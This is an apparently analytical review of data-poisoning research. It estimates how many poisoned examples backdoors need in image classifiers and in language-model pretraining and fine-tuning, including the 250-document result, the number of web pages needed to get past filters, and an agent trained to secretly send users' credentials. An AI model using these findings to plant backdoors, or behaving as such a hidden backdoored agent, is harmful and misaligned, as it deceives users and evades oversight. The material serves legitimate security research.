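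Other researchers also found that attacks are harder when the poisoned images are correctly labeled. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on a backdoor defense, reproduced the generator-based attack with a quarter of the target class poisoned. The attack success rate was 93% on CIFAR-10 but only 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. More recent clean-label attacks can be very effective, at least at high poison rates. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, ran six dirty-label and four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 with a default poison rate of 10%. A clean-label attack had the lowest success rate of the ten, at 70.5%, but the other three exceeded 95%. Tests at such a high rate are of little use for estimating how many images each attack needs.

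### Source classes, imbalance and model size

An attacker also decides which classes the trigger should affect. A trigger that turns any image into the target class is easy to learn, because the model only has to detect the trigger. The stop-sign attack was narrower, since the poisoned images all came from one class. If the attacker also wants the trigger to do nothing on other signs, the model has to detect both the sign and the sticker, which presumably takes more examples. Gu and colleagues succeeded with triggers that depend on the source class, but they did not measure how many more examples these needed.

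In an unbalanced dataset, the choice of source and target classes can reduce the number of poisoned images an attack needs. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, built versions of MNIST in which the largest class had between 2 and 200 times as many images as the smallest, along with a balanced version. They put a trigger on images from the smaller classes and labeled them as the largest one. They kept the number of poisoned images fixed at 45 (0.4%) in datasets whose class sizes decreased gradually, and at 18 (0.3%) in datasets with one large class and nine equally small ones. In both kinds of dataset, the attack success rate rose as the imbalance grew.

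Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards the largest class, which the poison only has to strengthen. Part of the effect may come from dataset size, since they created the imbalance by shrinking the smaller classes, which made a fixed number of poisoned images a larger share of the total. However, they report that unbalanced datasets were also more vulnerable at a fixed poison rate. Their experiment shows that a few dozen poisoned images or fewer can be more effective in unbalanced data, but they did not search for the smallest number that works. Real datasets are often far from balanced, so poison counts from balanced benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 may overstate how many images this kind of attack needs in practice.

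Larger models again seem to need less poison. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three vision transformers, image models with the same basic design as language models, on ImageNet data containing mislabeled images with a trigger. At a 1% poison rate, the backdoor worked on 97% of images for the largest model and fewer than 0.2% for the two smaller ones. At 10%, it worked on at least 97% for all three. The researchers tested only these two rates, so the threshold for the smaller models could be anywhere between them.

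### Label flipping and backdoors under one protocol

Most comparisons between goals combine results from different datasets and models. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) ran two attacks under the same conditions in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They used 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. One attack gave randomly chosen images random wrong labels. The other added a small visible trigger to images and gave them all the same wrong label. They tested both attacks on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

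The table shows the results at 5%, or 400 poisoned images. A negative loss is a gain in accuracy.

| Data and model | Accuracy lost to label flipping (points) | Clean accuracy lost to the backdoor (points) | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.4 | −0.1 | 98.6% |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 2.8 | 0.7 | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 0.6 | −0.1 | 100% |
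| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 1.9 | 0.7 | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 5.2 | 0.5 | 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 0.7 | 0.0 | 99.2% |

The backdoor success rate stayed between 96.7% and 100% at every poisoning rate. The largest loss of clean accuracy from a backdoor was 3.3 points, for the support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST at 20% poison. Random forests lost less than a point to label flipping at every rate but learned the backdoor almost perfectly, so a developer can infer little about a model's resistance to triggers from its resistance to mislabeled data.

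The comparison somewhat favours the backdoor, because random label flipping is a weak indiscriminate attack and an optimised one would do more damage. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed and 2,000 test images, so a 0.1-point difference is only one or two images. Neither limitation could explain the whole gap.

The poison rates tested were too high to show how few poisoned images a backdoor needs. The backdoor was already almost as effective at 5%, the lowest rate tested, as at 20%. The minimum for these small models is therefore below 400 images, and finding it would take a series of tests with much smaller poison counts, ideally repeated with several sizes of clean dataset.

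## A hidden cue planted in pretraining with 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published experiments in which they pretrained language models on corpora of different sizes, using several small numbers of poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining corpus and trained models of different sizes on the same amount of text. Developers normally train larger models on more text, so Souly and colleagues increased the amount of clean data with model size and kept the number of poisoned documents fixed.

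### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The experiment used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Models of every size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random places. Each setup was run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

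The planted behaviour was to answer with gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. In its account of the study, the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers took part, gives the example of someone who puts such triggers on a website to make models useless when they read it. Researchers can measure this behaviour during pretraining, but many others, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning.

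To test whether the attack worked, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end. They then compared the average perplexity per token of the two sets of continuations. Gibberish has high perplexity because it is unpredictable. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text had visibly broken down at that level.

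The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table shows the runs with 250 documents and 20 tokens per parameter. The values in the last two columns are approximate and based on Anthropic's charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per poisoned document | Documents seen when the behaviour appeared | Rise in perplexity at the end |
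|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 48 million | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 160 million | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 560 million | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 1 billion | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The smallest model learned the behaviour last and most weakly, even though its poison was the most concentrated. If the poison rate determined success, it should have been the easiest to attack. With 500 documents, the four models were hard to tell apart. All began to produce gibberish after roughly a quarter of training, or about 125 poisoned documents, and ended with rises of between about 355 and 460.

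The models trained with 250 and 500 poisoned documents therefore began responding to the hidden cue after seeing similar numbers of those documents, but at different points in training. This also suggests why 100 documents failed, since those runs ended before the models had seen as many poisoned documents as the other runs needed.

Larger models were also trained on more text in the comparison across four model sizes, as in the experiments on rival companies, so their faster learning may have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. Runs with half and twice the usual amount of text test the effect of clean data separately. For both the 600-million and the 2-billion-parameter model, the behaviour appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents at all three corpus sizes. This is direct evidence that adding clean text does not raise the number of poisoned documents needed,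 but it covers only a fourfold range of corpus size and the two smallest models.

Which explanation is right doesn't matter to an attacker as long as developers enlarge models and corpora together. It matters if a developer trains a small model on a very large corpus, because the small model would lack a large model's greater learning ability to offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues tested ratios only up to 40 tokens per parameter.

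### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is easy to teach because the model only has to stop predicting sensibly. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a second behaviour, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German while still writing coherent text. For this behaviour, they could report an attack success rate instead of a rise in perplexity.

To save computing, the researchers did not train these models from scratch. They started with Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints, or saved copies, from many points in training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its training, after 71,000 of 143,000 batches, and resumed training on mixtures of clean and poisoned text. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch and how often poisoned batches appeared.

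The overall poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had about the same attack success rate whatever their poison rate, even though a model at 0.1% has to train on 50 times as much data as a model at 5% to see that many.

All the runs were equally long, so the run with the lowest poisoning rate saw a fiftieth as many poisoned examples as the run with the highest, and the two can be compared only at low counts. The paper gives the length of the runs as 100 steps in one place and 300 in another. The batch mixtures it lists would put between 2% and 50% of examples under the attacker's control, so the lower rates presumably come from other mixtures or from a different denominator.

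Another experiment tested whether earlier training on clean text protects a model. Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each one, at the same learning rate, on a few batches made up entirely of poison. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches. The last checkpoint had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first and was no harder to poison.

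Four batches of Pythia's size contain 4,096 examples, far more than 250. The German experiments therefore support measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but they do not show that 250 is enough for every behaviour. Part of the difference comes from how the examples were packed into batches.

The German backdoor was also well hidden, since the poisoned model's scores on eight standard tests of language and reasoning were within one percentage point of the clean model's. Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. When training batches contained only poisoned data, the model switched to German on some of these phrases too, but the errors mostly disappeared after further training on clean text.

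### Dense batches need more poison

Souly and colleagues made poisoned examples 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and found that the larger the share, the more poisoned examples the model had to see before it learned the behaviour. They suggest that learning depends partly on the number of consecutive updates that include poison. Five hundred poisoned examples affect only one update if they are all in one batch, but ten if they are spread over ten batches. The researchers leave this explanation for others to test.

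An attacker who posts documents on the web is unlikely to run into this problem. If 250 documents landed at random among Pythia's 143,000 batches, the chance that no two shared a batch would be about 80%. The effect matters more for experiments, because researchers who concentrate their poison to save compute may overestimate how many examples an attacker needs.

### Clean training wears the behaviour down

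Souly and colleagues then trained some of the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate started near 100% for every mixture of poisoned and clean data, then fell slowly, at a speed that depended on the mixture. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Because they tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

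In a separate run, they trained a checkpoint from near the end of pretraining on five fully poisoned batches, then finished Pythia's normal schedule on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 10 to 100 clean steps would remove about as much of the behaviour as going from 100 to 1,000. Part of the backdoor remained when the schedule ended, after about 1,000 clean steps.

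This matters for the 250-document result because Souly and colleagues spread the poisoned documents evenly over the whole training run, so the model never had a long stretch of clean text in which to forget the behaviour. If all the poison fell in the first tenth of the corpus, training on the remaining nine tenths would weaken the behaviour, and the attacker might need more documents. None of the 72 models was trained this way.

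### What the authors claim and what they leave open

The evidence that pretraining attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned documents is strongest for one simple behaviour, in models of up to 13 billion parameters and corpora of up to 260 billion tokens. The German experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents also matters more than their share of the data for a second behaviour, but they used only one model. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. However, in a short announcement, two of the paper's co-authors, Xander Davies and Yarin Gal (2025), wrote that the vulnerability exists "regardless of model size or training data volume", which goes beyond what they tested.

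Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow, or whether it applies to more harmful behaviours. It notes that earlier work had already found two such behaviours, writing compromised code and bypassing safety rules, harder to plant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues also call their set of backdoors narrow and ask whether more complex behaviours require more documents.

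None of the 72 models went through post-training. Souly and colleagues say they have not shown that an attack can survive realistic post-training, so they have not shown a successful attack from start to finish. They tried a rough substitute on Pythia, training a poisoned model on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not they had first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

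That test probably favours the defender, because a developer who does not know the hidden behaviour cannot choose training examples that contradict it so directly. But a backdoor that is more useful to an attacker may be harder to preserve than a switch to German. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make models run an attacker's command. With 250 documents, the success rate after post-training was zero at every model size they tested.

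### Flat over a twentyfold range

Even for the gibberish behaviour, the experiments show only that the smallest sufficient count, $m^*(n)$, was between 100 and 250 documents for every corpus tested. They do not prove that the count stays constant, because it could have more than doubled from the smallest corpus to the largest without changing which runs succeeded.

Suppose that the count grows as a power of the size of the clean corpus:

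$$m^*(n) = k\,n^{b}$$

Between 12 and 260 billion tokens, $n$ grows by a factor of about 22 and $m^*$ by less than 2.5. Therefore

$$22^{b} < 2.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b < \frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 22} \approx 0.3$$

Which runs succeeded and which failed rules out proportional growth ($b=1$) and square-root growth ($b=0.5$), but not fifth-root growth ($b=0.2$). The next table extends several possible laws to 26 trillion tokens, 100 times the largest corpus tested, assuming that the attacker needs 250 documents at 260 billion tokens.

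| How $m^*$ grows | Increase from 12 to 260 billion tokens | Allowed by the results? | Documents needed at 26 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.0 times | Yes | 250 |
| With the logarithm of $n$ | 1.1 times | Yes | about 290 |
| With the fifth root of $n$ | 1.9 times | Yes | about 630 |
| In proportion to $n$ | 22 times | No | 25,000 |

The timing of the behaviour within each run gives finer evidence and shows no sign that larger models need more poisoned documents. But if larger models learn faster, that could hide some dilution of the poison. The differences between the growth laws that fit the results matter little in practice. Several hundred documents are still very few for an attacker to write, so a developer could not rely on slow growth for protection.

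Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to their own results. For the Pythia checkpoints they obtained

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\,b}}$$

where $b$ is now the number of poisoned batches. This unit is an inference from the results, since the paper labels the variable as a number of poisoned samples. The formula gives 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. It has no term for clean data. They warn, however, that many different formulas fit equally well over the range they studied, and that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations can produce another one. The formulas for their fine-tuning experiments do contain the size of the dataset, with the count growing as the logarithm of its logarithm. A curve of that kind looks flat in almost any experiment.

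A sudden rise in the number of documents needed is a greater risk to the extrapolation than slow growth. With 250 documents in 26 trillion tokens, the model would see one poisoned document about every 100 billion tokens. If it forgot what it had learned from one document before seeing the next, the behaviour might never build up, and the number of documents needed could rise sharply. The slow forgetting in the Pythia runs is only partly reassuring, because those models had already learned the behaviour fully.

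*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a similar limit in fine-tuning. The planted behaviour was again a reply in German, and each batch held 128 examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the behaviour once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples, where there was about one poisoned example for every two batches. In a different model trained with 100,000 clean examples, the behaviour appeared with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400.

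This result challenges the idea that the amount of clean data never matters, but the limit it found does not apply directly to pretraining. With batches as large as Pythia's, the 13-billion-parameter model would have trained on a poisoned document only about once in 500 batches, and it still learned the behaviour. The two studies differ in the model, the behaviour, the type of training and probably much else. Together they suggest that a fixed number of poisoned examples can work over a wide range of dataset sizes and then fail, and that the size at which it fails depends on that number.

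### Getting 250 documents into a corpus

Souly and colleagues themselves inserted the poison into the training data for the 72 models, so their experiments also don't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get it there. Graf and colleagues estimated this difficulty for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of web pages with their own text, then ran the pages through the filters that developers of open models use.

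They multiplied three probabilities. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final corpus would therefore have to try to poison about 190,000. Allowing for error in the estimate, Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

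This is probably too optimistic for an attacker planting the gibberish behaviour. The comments Graf and colleagues tested were readable questions and answers, and a text-quality filter may reject random characters more often. Paraphrasing the pages with a language model would also usually remove the trigger.

It is also uncertain whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or the total amount of poisoned text, because Souly and colleagues kept the average length of their poisoned documents at 1,680 tokens. The comments in the other study averaged 37.5 words, roughly a thirtieth of that length. If the total matters, 250 such comments would fall far short of the amount of poisoned text the 72 models were trained on. Anthropic argues that attackers were always limited mainly by access to the training data, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web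 page could make that page longer.

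## The same goals pursued through fine-tuning data

A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand examples, so a few dozen poisoned ones can make up several percent of it. Fine-tuning would therefore be much easier to attack than pretraining if success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Fine-tuning experiments mostly support the idea that the number determines success, but the numbers they report range from about 20 examples to more than 1,000.

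### A hundred examples among the instructions

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions with answers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model treat any text containing a chosen name as positive. They trained it for ten passes over ten datasets of about 500 examples each, and put poison in five of the datasets. They tested it on 13 tasks it had not trained on, such as spotting hate speech in comments.

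With 100 mislabeled examples, about 2% of the data, a 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of the negative texts that contained the name. The attacker again needed more examples when the labels were correct. With 100 correctly labeled examples the rate was 55.6%, and even 400 raised it only to 77.6%.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at every kind of task when the name appeared. The damage depended on the variety of the poisoned examples as well as their number. With 756 poisoned examples from two tasks, the model's scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points when the name was inserted, hardly more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost. With the same number of examples from 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

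These experiments kept the amount of clean data roughly fixed, so they cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoned post-training data have the same limitation.

### Clean data varied a hundredfold

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They tried to make the model answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Each dataset contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with the trigger followed by compliant answers, and an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger followed by refusals. The model trained on each example once.

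The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests without the trigger. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the results, in which $m$ is the poison count and $n$ the size of the dataset:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

For a 50% success rate, an attacker needs a calculated 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 fine-tuning examples and 20 among 100,000. The poison rate falls from 1.7% to 0.02%, but the attacker needs only about three more poisoned examples.

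They obtained similar results with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make it switch from English to German on a cue with a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to these runs gives only 32 to 37, perhaps because the published coefficients are rounded. The formulas are therefore a safer guide to how slowly the count grows than to its exact value.

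Most of the clean data in the Llama experiments was unrelated to the planted behaviour. The researchers varied the number of ordinary instructions but always matched the number of refusals to the number of poisoned examples. A developer's own safety data might contain thousands of refusals. These may do little to counteract the backdoor because they would not contain the trigger, but the experiments did not vary the number of refusals separately.

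A developer would also struggle to notice the attack from general test scores. The original Llama model scored 95% on one set of easy science questions. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 clean examples lowered the score to 50%, while fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples that included 100 poisoned ones lowered it only to 75%.

### Order and learning rate

Souly and colleagues mixed the poison evenly through the data in their main experiments, but they also tried putting all of it at the start or the end of fine-tuning. Poison at the start mostly failed because the ordinary instructions that followed weakened the behaviour, almost to nothing after 100,000 examples. Poison at the end worked with 100 or more poisoned examples but failed with 20.

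Twenty examples at the start left a partial backdoor, so the failure at the end is surprising. The earlier training on ordinary instructions must have made the model harder to poison, since the attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 ordinary instructions than after 10,000. In the pretraining experiments, by contrast, Pythia checkpoints with very different amounts of clean training were equally easy to poison. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation.

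The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, had a larger effect. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Many developers lower the learning rate steadily during training. With such a schedule, poisoned examples placed at the end of training failed even in larger numbers, while evenly mixed ones worked about as well as before.

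Wan and colleagues had also found that poisoning succeeded less often when the model was trained less intensively. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced the success rate of their 100 poisoned examples from 92.8% to 29.9%, and stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten reduced it to 21.4%. These changes also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy, by 8.0 and 4.5 points respectively.

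### A thousand examples for a hidden tool call

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as by running commands on the user's computer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send the user's credentials to an outsider once the system date reached a chosen year. The agents still did the work the user asked for and never mentioned the extra command in their replies. The attacker in this scenario trains and publishes the model, so he can use as much poison as he likes, but the researchers still measured how much he needs.

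They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times. Each run used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 benign ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations installed the behaviour, whatever the amount of benign data. At 750, the poison made up as much as 49% of the dataset. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations but remained unreliable well above that number. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign conversations, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have told from the loss which runs had learned the behaviour.

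Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned conversations matters, not their share of the data. Their evidence for a minimum number is good, since even a share of nearly one half was not enough when the number was too low. Their evidence that clean data offers no protection is weaker, because the amount of benign data varied only fourfold and 1,000 poisoned conversations were never less than 24% of the total. They also report no steady trend when they group the runs by share, but the table below, which uses their figures, shows a clear rise with one dip.

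| Poisoned share of the data | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

The number of poisoned conversations and their share of the data rose together in much of this experiment, so some increase in the effect is expected even if only the number matters. Testing the claim properly would require about 1,000 poisoned conversations among 100,000 benign ones, the range that Souly and colleagues covered for simpler behaviours.

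The one clear effect of benign data was to keep the behaviour tied to its trigger. When poisoned conversations did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. With 795 benign conversations, the median model with an installed backdoor sent the credentials on 94% of ordinary requests, which anyone watching its commands would notice. The upper limit on poison matters to an attacker who assembles the whole dataset. An outsider who slips examples into someone else's data will rarely contribute more than half of it, so his problem is contributing enough to reach the minimum.

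### Two dozen examples for a wrong label

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) is at the other end of the range. It studies adapters, small files of added weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its original parameters. Developers often fine-tune models this way, using a method called LoRA, and share the adapters on public sites. Lelle trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. A phrase at the start of the prompt was meant to make the classifier label a hijacking attempt harmless. The clean data contained 546 examples.

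| Poisoned examples | Average attack success over three runs |
|---|---|
| 15 | 31% |
| 17 | 39% |
| 19 | 56% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 22 | 69% |
| 23 | 92% |
| 24 | 94% |

In single runs with 10 or fewer poisoned examples, the attack almost never worked. Between 18 and 22, results differed widely between runs with the same count, and Lelle attributes this to the random choice of which examples to poison. Clean accuracy stayed around 95% throughout.

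The threshold changed with the set-up. With a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, five poisoned examples gave 58% success and 15 were enough for nearly every attack to work. With 25 examples on the small model, an adapter half the size reached only 53%, and a different trigger phrase reached 79%, compared with 100% for the original phrase. Lelle never varied the amount of clean data, so the figure of 24 examples, about 4% of the data, can't be used to predict what a larger dataset would require.

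### Why the thresholds differ by a factor of forty

The next table sets the experiments side by side. For Llama, the count comes from the fitted formula.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Passes over the data | Poison count | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label (Lelle) | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 5 to 6 | 23 | 92% |
| Compliance with harmful requests (Souly and colleagues) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1 | 17 to 20 | 50% |
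| Reply in German (Souly and colleagues) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 50 to 90 | over 80% |
| Positive label for a name (Wan and colleagues) | Tk-Instruct, 3 billion | 10 | 100 | 93% |
| Hidden tool call (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Qwen3, 4 billion | 2 | about 1,000 | at least 90% in many runs |

The definition of success explains little of the variation in how many examples are needed. Raising the required success rate from about half to 90% increased the number Lelle needed from 19 to 23, and in the Llama formula, going from 50% to 80% takes 13 more examples. The fourfold effect of the learning rate on GPT-3.5 suggests that training settings matter more.

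Neither explains the gap between the adapter and the tool call. Both studies trained LoRA adapters with the same initial learning rate. The tool-call experiments used a larger model and a larger adapter, both of which lowered the threshold in Lelle's tests. Lelle's models saw each example two to three times as often, but accounting for that still leaves a gap of about a factor of 16.

The planted behaviour probably explains most of the rest. Lelle's classifier had to give one of two one-word answers that it already gave all the time, whereas the agent had to learn an exact command it had never produced and insert it in the middle of a long conversation. The triggers also differ, because Lelle's phrase never appeared in clean data, while every benign conversation in the tool-call data carried a date and the model had to rely on the year alone to decide what to do. The benign dates act as near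 misses that contradict the poison, much as clean examples of a group counteract an attack on the group. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one element at a time.

An earlier study, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), compared three behaviours at the same stage, using the same numbers of poisoned examples for each. Models were fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned to teach them to answer harmful requests, to be hostile towards one politician, or to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned the hostility almost completely. The behaviour that depended on a date was again harder to teach. Of the GPT models tested, only GPT-4o mini learned to write the insecure code, and only moderately, with 100 poisoned examples.

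Bowen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether larger models are easier to poison. They repeated the experiments on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. After five passes over the data, larger models had on average learned more of the harmful answers and hostility from the same number of poisoned examples. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but was not statistically significant ($p = 0.13$).

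In one family, Gemma 2, the trend reversed, and larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may be unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, nearly all the trends are significant, but leaving out a family after seeing its results makes the test less convincing. Wan and colleagues also found mixed results. Larger models learned more readily to treat a name as positive, but their 11-billion-parameter model resisted the attack on all tasks better than the smallest one. Larger models therefore often need fewer examples, but not for every behaviour or in every family.

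### Poisoned preferences

Post-training also uses preference data, in which each example pairs two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. The model learns to favour answers like the better one. An attacker can poison this data by marking the answer he wants as better.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of attack on preference learning, using 22 models and eight scenarios. The poison's effect was log-linear in the poison ratio, and the backdoors also responded to some triggers absent from the poisoned data. Larger models were not consistently more resistant, and the effect of size varied by model family. Because the study relates the poison's effect to a ratio, it does not settle whether an attacker would need more poisoned pairs in a larger preference set.

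*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts the same training procedure. After ordinary fine-tuning, each model trains for one pass on preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned to make it speak negatively of AI whenever the subject comes up. The attack success rate rose in both models tested, but they learned to rate the attacker's answers above the alternatives more thoroughly than they learned to write such answers.

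This gap may make preference data harder to poison than supervised examples. A supervised example trains the model to produce the attacker's answer word for word, while a preference pair only trains it to make that answer more likely than one alternative, so the model can learn the preference and still write something else. Poisoning 10% of a large dataset would also take many examples, but the experiment did not look for the smallest amount that works.

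### What changes between pretraining and fine-tuning

The switch from English to German is the only behavior that the same team has planted in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The Pythia checkpoints needed 4,096 examples in pretraining, while GPT-3.5 needed 50 to 90 in fine-tuning. At face value, fine-tuning took about 50 times fewer examples.

Much of that difference may come from how the two experiments grouped their examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on one example at a time, so 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced as many updates to the model. Pythia's 4,096 examples were packed into four batches and produced only four updates. If the number of updates matters, the pretraining figure is much higher than scattered examples would require. The models and learning rates also differed. The count for this behaviour can vary widely even within fine-tuning, since *Homeopathic Learning*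 needed several hundred examples.

Fine-tuning can require more poisoned examples than pretraining when the target behaviours differ. Gibberish took at most 250 documents in pretraining, while the hidden tool call took about 1,000 conversations in fine-tuning. An attacker who wants a complicated action should not expect to need only a few poisoned examples in fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning data gives attackers a more dependable advantage in timing. Poison in a pretraining corpus must survive the rest of pretraining and all of post-training, whereas poison mixed evenly through the last fine-tuning set is followed by almost no clean training. The advantage disappears if the developer keeps training, as the Llama experiments with early poison showed. Fewer outsiders can reach fine-tuning data than pretraining data, although some public instruction sets accept examples from anyone.

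## Planted behaviours that must survive clean post-training

An attacker who poisons only the pretraining corpus gains nothing if clean post-training removes the planted behaviour. The models that learned to output gibberish from 250 poisoned documents never went through post-training. Two other studies put poisoned models through full post-training, and the amount of poison needed depended heavily on the target behaviour.

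### Four behaviours at one poison rate

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poison. They tried to plant four behaviours, each in a separate set of models. They then trained every model on clean conversations and clean preference pairs, including safety examples, and counted a behaviour as persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model.

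| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a known extraction attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product or one false fact in a comparison | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's side |

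Three of the four behaviours persisted, but a behaviour only needed a measurable effect to count as persisting. The gibberish trigger took over almost every answer, while the preferences only had to shift more than they did in clean models. An attacker who wants a dependable result might need to poison much more than 0.1% of the data for some of these behaviours.

The most surprising failure is in planting compliance with harmful requests. When Souly and colleagues did this through fine-tuning data, their fitted formula gave a 50% success rate for about 20 examples, but in pretraining, 100 million tokens were not enough. Part of the reason may be that, as they point out, a model fresh from pretraining tends to continue a harmful request with harmful text anyway, so the trigger makes little difference at that stage. Post-training then teaches the model to refuse, which directly opposes the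 planted behaviour. Ordinary post-training data contains nothing that similarly opposes producing gibberish after a rare trigger.

The attack failed to make the models' answers more harmful than a clean model's, but the models often produced incoherent text when the prompt contained the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern, since they trained them on only about 5% of the text used in the full training run for that model family. They contrast their result with that of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whose backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining.

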